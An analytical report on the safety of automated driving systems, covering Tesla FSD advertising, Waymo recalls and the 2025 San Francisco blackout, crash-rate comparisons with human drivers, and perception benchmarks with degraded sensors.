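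A footnote on Tesla's website states that FSD needs active supervision and does not make the car autonomous, which makes the driver responsible under SAE International's definitions. Tesla's advertising has been less careful. In its letter, NHTSA lists 15 public statements and asks whether they imply more capability than the system has. They include a Tesla post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and one by its chief executive, Elon Musk, that it "can operate in all conditions". According to another post, FSD can react safely to any strange scenario, however rare, because Tesla's fleet drives half a million miles every three and a half minutes. A huge fleet does collect examples of rare objects, but more driving does not restore the view of a camera blinded by glare, fog or dust, which NHTSA points out are common.

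NHTSA appears to have announced no outcome by early December 2026.

### Stopped school buses and a towed pickup

Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, runs Level 4 robotaxis that use lidar, radar and cameras and have nobody in the driver's seat. Several of its recalls concern cars that detected the relevant object but responded to it incorrectly.

In an early case of cars with shared software repeating a mistake, two Waymo cars hit the same pickup minutes apart in Phoenix in December 2023. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so that it stuck out across two lanes. After the first crash the tow truck drove on, and the second car hit the pickup a few minutes later. Neither crash injured anyone. Waymo said its software predicted the pickup's motion wrongly because the pickup's orientation did not match the tow truck's. Both cars ran the same software, so a second crash was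 far more likely than it would have been with two human drivers. Waymo updated the whole fleet within about a month and recalled 444 vehicles in February 2024.

The school-bus recall has a longer history. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta failed to stay stopped for one. In October, NHTSA opened an evaluation based on a single media report, reasoning that a fleet driving about two million miles a week had probably done the same thing elsewhere.

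NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's explanation, traces the school-bus fault to an interaction between two features that each made sense alone. One kept the cars from getting in the way of priority vehicles, such as buses, and had been in the software for some time without causing this behaviour. The other was a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do, introduced in a release dated 20 August. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was holding the bus up and drove past it.

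Waymo's engineers found the fault in October and repaired the fleet between 5 and 17 November. In December, the company recalled 3,067 vehicles, which already had the new software. It knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions, and it noted that the cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians as they passed. But a car may have very little time to stop if a child steps out from behind a bus, which is why the law requires drivers to stay stopped.

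The incidents continued, and by 1 December Austin's school district had counted 20 citations since the start of the school year, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was loading children. It then sent remote assistance the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) counts six vehicles that passed this bus, five of them driven by humans. No update to the August software could have prevented this, because the car had stopped correctly and drove on only after the agent's wrong answer.

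Talk1370, an Austin radio station, reported that the NTSB later added a case from 25 March to its inquiry. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into whether the repair had worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). NHTSA says it opened the query because most of the incidents reported during its evaluation came after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished updating the fleet.

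This doesn't show whether the repair worked, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the repair and the period since then has been several times as long. The incident rate could have halved and most of the incidents would still have come after the repair. Waymo's defence has a similar weakness. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, reports the company's statement that it has received no school-bus citation since March, but schools were closed for the summer in the middle of that period, and a citation requires a camera or a witness. A fair test would compare incidents per encounter with a stopped bus before and after the repair, which Waymo could probably calculate from its own records.

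### Flooded roads and closed lanes

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. Nobody was hurt. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a defect that might make the cars slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. Stopping on a fast road is also risky, but a car can lose control in flood water even when crossing slowly.

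The recall covered 3,791 vehicles and all the driverless software that Waymo had used since March 2022, so the weakness had been present in the whole fleet for four years. The filing's history of the problem begins on the day of the San Antonio incident. A serious fault stayed hidden that long even though flooded roads are not unusual, so a fleet's clean record shows little about how it will handle situations it has seldom met.

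Waymo's first remedy, begun the same day, was to narrow the operational design domain. It used weather rules and map changes to keep cars away from places and times with a high risk of flooding on faster roads, but did not change how the software assesses hazards. This approach is quick and probably effective when the weather forecast is right, but it would not prevent a car from encountering flooding from a burst water main. Waymo was still developing a permanent repair when it filed the recall in May.

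Roadworks have proved harder to handle. In spring 2026, several Waymo cars drove past closed freeway ramps into construction sites, and in June the company recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). One passenger wrote that their car drove through cones and around trucks with a police siren behind it. Waymo had taken its cars off freeways in May. It updated their software to handle construction and emergency closures better, and at the end of July it was preparing to return them to freeways around San Francisco (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*).

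Waymo's return to freeways lasted less than four months. On 17 November, California ordered the company off the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard". *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (KTVU, 2026) reports that the company linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. Waymo then stopped freeway driving throughout the country. It had offered freeway driving in five of its 13 areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Waymo then issued a new recall of 4,488 vehicles, after its cars had entered closed freeway lanes 11 times. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports that Waymo had no final repair and was keeping its cars off freeways for the time being.

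Closed lanes are difficult partly because crews lay them out differently each night. A map can't list every layout in advance, and a gap in a row of cones can look like an opening. Software that passes a test on the layouts behind one recall may fail on others. Similarly, Uber and Cruise demonstrated that their revised software would have handled their own crashes, but it may still fail in different situations. After the closed-lane recall, the repaired cars went back on the road, and within months the regulator faced the same kind of problem again.

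### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

The largest robotaxi fleet failure in these files occurred during a blackout and involved no crash. On the afternoon of 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and the traffic lights in the affected area went dark.

Waymo had designed its cars to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns. Sometimes, though, a car requests confirmation from remote assistance that it may proceed, and it stands still until somebody answers. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from the following days, says that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog and held up cars on crowded streets. Waymo had introduced the confirmations out of caution when its fleet was smaller.

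In January, Waymo gave a fuller account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 3 p.m., Waymo began returning cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. Requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 p.m., and responses slowed. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back. The suspension stopped new trips, but any car returning through the blackout still had to cross junctions where the traffic lights were out.

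During those 11 hours, the fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help, almost two for every car in the area. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the cars in the rest. Waymo reasonably cautions that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion or other people's erratic driving, and that it can't always tell whether a car really needed the help it received. But the total excludes stops shorter than two minutes, and a car that stands still for 90 seconds at a busy junction without lights is a considerable nuisance. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, there would have been roughly one for every four or five signals crossed. So the cars usually coped, as Waymo says, but a human driver who stopped for two minutes at one dark junction in five would soon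 be taken off the road.

Waymo wrote that it knew of two cars that police or firefighters had moved by hand, and that it could not speculate about the responders' wider experience. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, city officials at a hearing on 2 March 2026 reported at least 63 manual retrievals, which is consistent with Waymo's percentage. They also reported that robotaxis had delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the substation fire. SFCTA's summary states that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but only 829 were in the area, so it must have counted each stop as a separate car. SFMTA, the city's transport agency, acknowledges on behalf of the city's emergency services that city records cannot fully show how those services were affected.

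How long the cars blocked traffic remains unknown. At the hearing, Waymo's representatives apologised for the disruption but declined to disclose its length or the ratio of remote staff to cars. Outsiders would need those two numbers most to judge whether the disruption could happen again.

### How the backlog grew

An example with invented numbers illustrates the mechanism. Suppose 20 people answer requests and each request takes half a minute on average, so together they can handle 40 a minute. If requests arrive at random and vary in length, standard queueing formulas give the following waits.

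| Requests per minute | Wait for an answer |
|---|---|
| 20 | Practically none |
| 36 | About 8 seconds on average |
| 50 | 7.5 minutes after half an hour, 15 minutes after an hour, and still growing |

In the last row, ten more requests arrive each minute than the staff can answer. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and at 40 answers a minute, a car that joins the queue then waits 7.5 minutes. The wait grows without limit as long as requests arrive faster than the staff can answer them.

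In practice, the size of the fleet limits the queue, because a car that is already waiting does not send another request. If all 829 cars in this example were waiting, the last would get its answer after about 21 minutes, which is still too long if that car is blocking an ambulance.

The example also shows why such a system can seem to work well until shortly before it fails. At 36 requests a minute, the staff are busy 90% of the time but the wait is only 8 seconds, so a manager who watches waiting times would see nothing alarming. An increase of less than 40% in requests then raises the wait to many minutes. This fits Waymo's account, in which the early hours of the outage passed without notable trouble and the delays appeared at around 5 p.m. Delays also continue after the overload ends. If the rate falls back to 20 a minute after an hour of overload, the staff need another half an hour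 to clear the 600 requests that have piled up.

Delays on the street can be worse than the formula predicts, because waiting cars can hold up others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who specialises in automated driving, notes that the videos show some robotaxis blocking others. If staff answer requests strictly in order, they may help a car that still cannot move because the one in front of it is waiting for help. Smith suspects that poor methods of sorting and assigning requests are common in the industry and can lengthen delays well beyond what a staff shortage would explain. He wrote most of this before Waymo's explanation appeared and labelled it speculation, but Waymo's account of a backlog supports the general idea. Waymo later told the hearing that it had created a triage system for operational problems.

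A small staff can serve a large fleet because the cars usually need help at different times. A blackout leaves hundreds of them needing help at once, and a flood, an earthquake or a large public event could do the same. Smith adds the case in which the power cut also takes down the mobile network, so that no request for help gets through.

### Waymo's changes and its critics

Waymo's changes mostly reduce the number of requests its cars send to staff. Staff can now mark a region as blacked out, and because dark signals are likely there, the cars cross them with fewer confirmations. An internal alarm also goes off when requests about dead signals suddenly increase, so that the company can react sooner. In the example above, halving the requests from 50 to 25 a minute would remove the queue entirely, whereas solving the problem with staff alone would take more than 25 additional people on duty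 at all times for an event that happens perhaps once in several years. Reducing requests therefore makes sense, but it removes a check that Waymo once thought prudent. The changes also help only with blackouts, and the next surge of requests may have a different cause.

Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the incident an "operational management failure". He is right that the bottleneck was in operations, but the software and the staffing were parts of one design. If a car must wait for staff to answer before it may leave a junction, it can be no more dependable than their responses.

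Smith's main objection is that a Level 4 ADS can reach a minimal risk condition, which is supposed to be a safe fallback, just by stopping in its lane. For four years, Smith has urged SAE to set a minimum standard for such stops. Smith argues that a system arguably belongs at Level 3 if the car pauses in an active lane, in a way no human driver would, while it waits for advice. Relabelling the system would not have moved the stopped cars, and a Level 3 label would suggest a human ready to take over, which these cars did not have. But the underlying complaint is sound, because the definition does not account for how long a stop lasts, and a stop that is harmless for ten seconds can become dangerous after ten minutes.

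City officials complained mainly about communication. Mayor Daniel Lurie said the city had heard that robotaxis were in the way of emergency vehicles, and that Waymo cleared the streets after a call to its chief executive, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Lurie wanted the company to act before anyone had to call. At the March hearing, officials said Waymo had taken almost an hour to respond in one case. Both sides agreed that the city relied too heavily on firefighters and police to move stranded cars. Waymo had told the state commission in January that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that called for new rules.

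On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars stalled again during San Francisco's holiday celebrations and contributed to gridlock. Less than two weeks later, Lurie asked the state for tougher rules on robotaxis during major events and emergencies, as ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports. The traffic lights had power this time, so a map of blacked-out districts would not have helped.

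## Crash rates: what fleet statistics show and miss

Researchers compare a fleet's crashes per mile with those of the human drivers around it, because a list of failures alone can't show which is more dangerous. A reliable comparison takes a great many miles, and a low crash rate on ordinary days may be a poor guide to how the fleet will perform in a flood or a blinding sunset.

### How many miles a claim needs

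If a fleet's true rate is λ deaths per mile and deaths occur independently, its chance of driving n miles without a death is e^(−λn). That chance falls to 5% when λn is about 3, so if a fleet has driven n miles without a death, its true rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this to the American death rate of the time, 1.09 per 100 million miles, and calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. At the 2024 rate of 1.20, given by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, the distance is 250 million miles.

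One death raises the requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million, and a second raises it to about 580 million. Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires roughly 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the older human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not prove a vehicle safe before its release, because the fleets of 2016 would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive enough miles. Waymo's cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a driver by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), and they added about 100 million in the next six months. At that pace, driving 8.8 billion miles would still take more than 40 years.

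There have been too few fatal crashes so far to tell whether robotaxis have a higher or lower death rate than human drivers. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, reports that Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes by about 127 million miles, without being directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at Berkeley, pointed out that this is a higher death rate than the American average of about one per 80 million miles. But two crashes are compatible with any rate from one per 18 million miles to one per 520 million.

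Raifman's comparison is also lopsided because the national figure counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved, while the Waymo figure counts every fatal crash that involved a Waymo car. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), provides a fairer human figure. Its counts for Waymo's cities imply that a human driver was in a fatal crash about once per 45 million miles, excluding freeways. Compared with that rate, Waymo's record looks a little better than average, but two crashes are far too few to rely on. Koopman has estimated that a clear comparison will take about 2 billion miles, and Waymo agrees that it does not have enough yet.

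### Waymo against human drivers

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so reliable injury rates can be estimated from fewer miles. Waymo regularly updates a comparison with human drivers on its website. The latest version covers 271.3 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver up to June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Crashes with | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
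|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The Waymo column corresponds to about 3, 80 and 183 crashes. The intervals follow from those counts if crashes are independent and the human rates are exact.

Waymo's staff calculate the human rates by dividing police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles by the miles people drive in the same counties, excluding freeways. They give more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most, since crash rates vary widely within a city. Scanlon and colleagues, all of Waymo, note that the company's commercial launch in San Francisco moved its driving into busier districts, where the expected human rate was over 30% above the county's. For the injury row only, the staff also correct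 for the estimated 32% of injury crashes not reported to police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction 74%, so the conclusion does not depend on it.

The reduction varies a lot with the type of crash. In collisions with other vehicles at intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes, compared with 404 expected at the human rate. In front-to-rear crashes, they had 88, compared with 169 expected. Nearly half of the injury crashes that Waymo avoided were at intersections, mostly in ordinary traffic. This gain in safety is real, but it comes from reliably handling familiar situations, where a driver that never gets tired, drunk or distracted has an obvious advantage.

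Waymo did this work itself, but it used crash reports that anyone can download. An earlier version by its researchers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on another comparison, using liability claims over 25.3 million miles. Property damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers, and injury claims were 92% lower. Compared with people driving recent models, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Claims don't depend on anyone calling the police, so their agreement with the crash data is reassuring.

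The best outside check is the IIHS study. Teoh and colleagues read the reports of 736 ADS crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22%. Of those, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, which is 68% (95% interval 60% to 75%) below the human rate of 4.06. For injury crashes the reduction was 81%, almost exactly Waymo's own figure.

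If Waymo's cars often braked for things that weren't there, other drivers should run into the back of them unusually often. In the same data, Waymo's cars were rear-ended 40% less often than human drivers, though the uncertainty interval just includes no difference. They ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often, based on two crashes. They had three crashes with cyclists, too few to tell whether Waymo was better or worse.

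The IIHS result for San Francisco was much weaker than the rest, at 35% fewer crashes. The choice of human drivers for comparison probably explains a good part of this. Teoh and colleagues put the human injury-crash rate there at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo's current benchmark is 6.71. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of that fivefold gap. More of it is probably because the IIHS averaged over the whole urban area, including suburbs, while Waymo's cars drove mainly in the dense city. If so, the 35% understates Waymo's advantage. In Austin, the IIHS found a crash rate 3% above the human rate, but that figure is based on only two crashes.

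Companies must report crashes to NHTSA but not miles driven, so the IIHS had to get Waymo's mileage from Waymo itself. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) notes that no other company volunteers its mileage. These results therefore cannot be extended to Tesla, Zoox or any other company.

### What crash reports add and leave out

Raw crash counts make robotaxis look worse than they are. Until June 2025, companies had to report any physical contact, even a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot. Human drivers, by contrast, fail to report more than half of their crashes, including about a third of those with injuries. Companies also file multiple reports on the same incident, and Cruise and its owner, General Motors, each filed on every Cruise crash. Teoh and colleagues removed the duplicates and reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents.

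Injury counts have the opposite bias, because a robotaxi can crash with nobody inside. About half of the driverless Waymo cars in the IIHS sample were empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 28% of reportable driverless crashes caused an injury, against 66% of comparable human crashes. Among occupied robotaxis the share was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes have fallen as much as injury crashes. This is a good reply, because empty cars can make a crash less harmful but can't explain the large drop in crashes violent enough to deploy airbags.

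Researchers can misread the federal files in other ways. A tow usually suggests a serious crash, but operators also tow robotaxis that cannot resume driving by themselves, perhaps because a sensor was knocked. Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the ADS vehicle was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was. Operators also record driverless cars differently. Waymo enters "none" as the driver type, while Cruise entered a remote operator. A researcher who selects "none" for 2021 to 2024 gets 455 Waymo crashes and one from all other operators combined.

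The companies also write the crash descriptions. Jang used a language model to classify them and checked its answers against the recorded points of contact. Those records showed the ADS vehicle hitting the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model classified only 7 of them that way, because its answers tended to follow the operator's account of who hit whom. Human readers may be less easily misled, but they work from the same text, and a company can leave things out of it, as Cruise did with the dragging in San Francisco.

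Teoh and colleagues checked their classifications against the police involvement recorded in the data. Police were involved in 16% of the crashes they had judged not reportable, 42% of those judged maybe reportable and 68% of those judged reportable. They take this as a sign that their method overstates the number of ADS crashes that reach the police. But those percentages correspond to about 180 crashes with police involvement, slightly more than the 159 they counted as reportable or maybe reportable. Raising Waymo's count in the same proportion would lower the reduction only from 68% to about 64%.

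### Dusk, rain and turning

An average over all conditions can't reveal whether a fleet does badly in some of them. Abdel-Aty and Ding made a well-known attempt to find out in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (2024). They matched each of 548 Californian crashes of vehicles with an ADS to five crashes of human-driven vehicles at the same place, or within five miles if there were too few. They also matched the type of road and controlled for day of the week and time of day. They then used a statistical model to estimate which circumstances were more typical of the ADS crashes.

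The researchers concluded that ADSs were safer than human drivers in most situations. Compared with human drivers' crashes, ADS crashes were less likely to have happened in rain, with odds about a third as high. They were more likely to have happened at dawn or dusk, with odds 5.25 times as high (95% interval 2.6 to 10.8), and during turns, with odds 1.99 times as high (1.4 to 2.8). The researchers suggested that the dusk result may be due to cameras and software adapting poorly to quickly changing light.

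The mechanism is plausible, but the comparison cannot establish the risk because it includes only crashes, not safe trips. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes in a million miles, 5 of them at dusk, and automated cars have 20 in the same distance, 3 of them at dusk. The odds that a crash happened at dusk are more than three times as high for automated cars as for human drivers, even though automated cars had fewer dusk crashes. Abdel-Aty and Ding acknowledge that they compare crashes only with other crashes, yet they write in their abstract that the crashes "occur more frequently".

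The dusk figure has further problems. Before matching, dawn and dusk accounted for 3.5% of crashes in the study's wider set of automated vehicles, which includes Level 2 cars, and 4.9% of crashes involving human drivers. After matching, the odds for automated vehicles were five times as high as for human drivers. Matching can reverse a result by removing a real distortion, but the study had already controlled for time of day, which largely determines whether it is dusk. The estimate must therefore come from remaining differences, such as the season. If the 3.5% share also holds for the 548 matched crashes, the estimate rests on about 19 of them. The crashes also date from 2023 or earlier, and many involved test cars with a human supervisor.

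Newer data do not support the finding on turning, at least for driverless cars. Jang found that the share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. This result also compares shares of crashes, not crashes per mile, and the language model's crash-type labels matched the structured data only 74% of the time. Waymo's low rate of intersection crashes per mile is stronger evidence, though it covers one company and does not separate turning crashes from other intersection crashes.

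The IIHS study has the most recent breakdown of crashes by light and weather, but Teoh and colleagues had no mileage broken down by either. They found that 26 of the 64 Waymo crashes (41%) happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. Dividing by all miles, day and night, gives 0.52 crashes in the dark per million miles for Waymo and 1.09 for human drivers. If both did the same share of their driving after dark, Waymo's crash rate was about half the human rate in the dark and about a quarter of it in the light. But robotaxis may well do more of their driving at night than private cars do, in which case Waymo's advantage over human drivers could be as large in the dark as in the light.

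Waymo had two crashes on wet roads. The same calculation gives a rate one-fifth of the human rate, again assuming that Waymo's cars and human drivers did the same share of their driving on wet roads. If Waymo's share was only one-fifth of the human share, the advantage would disappear. The human drivers in the comparison live in Waymo's mostly dry service areas, so the size of any advantage depends on how often Waymo kept its cars off the road when it rained.

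### Disengagements

When automated cars had driven too few miles to establish crash rates, California's disengagement reports provided an alternative measure. A disengagement occurs when a test car leaves automated mode because of a technical problem or when its human driver takes over for safety. In an early study of these reports, *Autonomous Vehicles*, Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016) attributed 56% of disengagements to system failures and found that drivers initiated 27%. Companies had reported only twelve accidents, so disengagements seemed to provide much more data.

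Disengagement data are richer, but it is hard to know what they measure. A cautious driver who takes over at the first doubt produces more disengagements than a complacent one in the same car. A company can lower its count by testing on easy roads, while one that seeks out difficult roads will look worse but learn more. The count also omits mistakes that neither the car nor the driver notices. The Tempe crash and all the errors that led to it would be a single entry in a table of disengagements.

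The measure no longer applies once the driver's seat is empty, because nobody is there to take over. Requests for remote assistance are the closest substitute, but companies do not routinely publish them. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, argues in Zipper's article that safety figures mean little without information on this human help. Her argument is fair for robustness, as the San Francisco blackout showed, but it goes too far for crash rates, since a crash prevented with human help is still prevented.

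### From a low average to rare conditions

A fleet's overall crash rate is the average of its rates in each condition, weighted by the share of miles it drives there, so conditions with few miles hardly affect it. If Waymo's cars had injury crashes at 100 times their usual rate in a condition that made up 0.1% of their driving, or about 271,000 miles, that condition would account for only 18 of the 183 injury crashes. The overall reduction would still be 82%, even though the cars would have 67 injury crashes per million miles in that condition.

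A fleet's crash record doesn't show how its cars would cope with conditions the company keeps them out of. Waymo suspended its service during the San Francisco blackout and kept cars away from roads likely to flood. These precautions make the fleet safer, but they also limit what its record can show. Its main cities also get almost no snow. Waymo's published comparison excludes freeways too, so even a serious crash in a closed freeway lane would not change its percentages.

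Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's centre for automated driving, told Zipper that most of Waymo's miles were on streets with speed limits of 35 mph or less. Liu also said about 95% of the situations in which automated cars crash or disengage are routine for human drivers. If that figure is even roughly right, an ADS can be much better than people on average and still fail in situations that people would handle.

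Waymo explains that it cannot adjust for the time of day because states publish human mileage only as an annual average. This prevents a fair comparison with human drivers, but Waymo could still compare its own crash rates across conditions, because it knows when, where and in what weather each of its cars has driven. If it published miles by rainfall and light, anyone could check whether its cars crash more often in rain or darkness. Scanlon and colleagues urge developers to release more detail on the factors that affect crash rates.

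The intervals around these rates also assume that crashes are independent. That is reasonable when a tired driver hits a robotaxi, but not when the cause is a fault in software that every car shares. The blackout therefore tested Waymo's design only once, even though it involved 829 cars. A fleet may drive 271 million miles and go through only one citywide blackout. The blackout and the incidents in which Waymo's cars illegally passed school buses also had little effect on the crash statistics, because nobody was hit.

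Koopman thinks companies should "reset the odometer" after a major software update, since nobody knows whether the new version will be as good as the old one. Waymo answers that researchers commonly pool several versions of a safety technology, and that splitting the data makes every estimate less certain. In a mailing-list reply to Kalra and Paddock's argument, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a safety researcher takes a middle position. The researcher argues that companies have some evidence about a car's safety before they release it, so the miles driven should add to whatever confidence the design and earlier testing already justify. An update then weakens the old evidence without erasing it. The weakness of this approach, as the researcher admits, is that the final confidence depends heavily on the initial confidence.

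For serious injuries, restarting the mileage count with each new software version would cause less delay than one might expect. Human drivers have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so a new version needs about 14 million miles without one to show that it is no worse. Waymo's fleet drove that far in less than four weeks in the first half of 2026. For deaths, the same test would take more than a year, and further updates would replace the version before the test ended. Mileage also doesn't cover conditions the fleet hasn't met, so four weeks of dry weather would not test how a version handles heavy rain.

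## Perception tests with degraded or missing sensors

Researchers can test how detection software handles dense fog or a failed lidar without waiting for a fleet to encounter them. They damage the sensor data from recorded drives and measure how many objects the software still finds. A set of these damaged recordings is called a corruption benchmark. Each scene exists in a clean and a damaged version, so a drop in the score must come from the damage, and anyone can repeat the test on another network.

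### Building and scoring a benchmark

Most of the benchmarks below start from nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 drives of 20 seconds each in Boston and Singapore. The cars carried six cameras, five radars and a 32-beam lidar, and annotators drew boxes around the objects in two frames from each second of driving. Researchers usually test on 150 of these drives, which contain about 122,000 labelled objects, according to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026). To build a benchmark, they alter the images or lidar points and keep the original labels, since the objects are still in the same places.

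Some alterations follow the physics of the sensor. *FogDrive* (2026), a dataset of simulated drives, uses a standard formula for camera fog. A pixel showing an object at distance d keeps a share t = e^(−βd) of the object's light, where β increases with the fog's density, and takes the remaining 1 − t from the grey of the fog. If β is 0.05 per metre, a car 20 m away keeps 37% of its light and one 60 m away keeps 5%. *Occluded nuScenes* (Kumar, Brophy and colleagues, 2025) uses cruder alterations. It overlays dirt, water blur, scratches and haze on the camera images, switches off one of the five radars, adds random errors to radar positions, and deletes lidar points at random or in a chosen sector.

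Several earlier benchmarks established the practice of testing perception networks on damaged sensor data. RoboBEV damages the images given to camera-only networks, and Robo3D does the same with lidar data. nuScenes-R simulates hard failures, such as a dead sensor or a lidar that covers only part of its surroundings. nuScenes-C simulates the effects of weather, noise, motion and misalignment at five severities. MultiCorrupt tests networks that use both cameras and lidar on ten kinds of damage at three severities.

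The usual score is mean average precision (mAP). A detection counts as correct if its centre lies within a set distance of a real object of the same class. The scoring program goes through the detections from most to least confident, tracking precision (the share of detections so far that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects found). Average precision is precision averaged over the whole range of recall. The nuScenes benchmark calculates it for distances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m, then averages the results over those distances and ten object classes.

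In a simplified example with four real cars, a detector returns four detections, of which the third is false. Precision is 1, 1 and 0.75 at the three correct detections, and the missed car counts as zero, so average precision is 2.75/4, or 0.69. In fog, the same detector returns three detections, of which the second is false. Average precision falls to (1 + 0.67)/4, or 0.42, which is 61% of the original score. Hao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters for Robust Multi-Sensor HD Map Construction?*, call this percentage the resilience score and average it over kinds and severities of damage.

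Since mAP ignores errors in quantities such as speed, *nuScenes* (2019), which introduced the dataset, proposed a broader detection score:

NDS = [5 × mAP + Σ(1 − error)] / 10

The sum covers errors in position, size, orientation, velocity and attributes such as whether a person is sitting or standing, each capped at 1. If all five errors in the example stay at 0.3, NDS falls from 0.69 to 0.56, so the detector retains 80% of its NDS but only 61% of its mAP. NDS can make the loss of a sensor look milder than mAP does because the five errors are measured only on objects that the detector found. The scores below are mAP on a scale of 0 to 100 unless stated otherwise.

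### Why a fused network can collapse

Many networks combine camera and lidar data in a shared bird's-eye view, a grid of the ground around the car seen from above. BEVFusion is one of the most studied, and *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (Kumar, Brophy and colleagues, 2025) describes its steps.

BEVFusion first uses a neural network to convert each camera image into features, which are numbers describing what each part of the image shows. Since a camera does not measure distance, the network estimates how likely various distances are for each pixel and spreads the pixel's features along its line of sight in those proportions. BEVFusion then adds up the features above each square of ground to form a camera grid. A separate network converts the lidar points into a grid with the same squares. BEVFusion stacks the two grids, and further layers merge them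 and predict where objects are, how large they are and how they are moving.

How well the merging layers work with a missing sensor depends on their training. If both sensors were always present during training, the layers can come to depend on the lidar, which locates objects more precisely. An empty lidar grid is then unlike anything in the training data, and the output can be useless even though the camera grid is intact. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, tested this on nuScenes-R. The table combines their BEVFusion results with those from the occlusion study, which used a copy of the network that scored slightly higher.

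| Fault | Clean mAP | mAP with fault | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soiled camera images | 68.5 | 65.7 | Kumar and colleagues |
| No cameras | 66.9 | 56.2 | Zhang and colleagues |
| 60% of lidar points deleted at random | 68.5 | 64.0 | Kumar and colleagues |
| 90% of lidar points deleted at random | 68.5 | 50.1 | Kumar and colleagues |
| Lidar reduced from 32 beams to 4 | 66.9 | 41.2 | Zhang and colleagues |
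| Lidar covering only 120° ahead | 66.9 | 20.2 | Zhang and colleagues |
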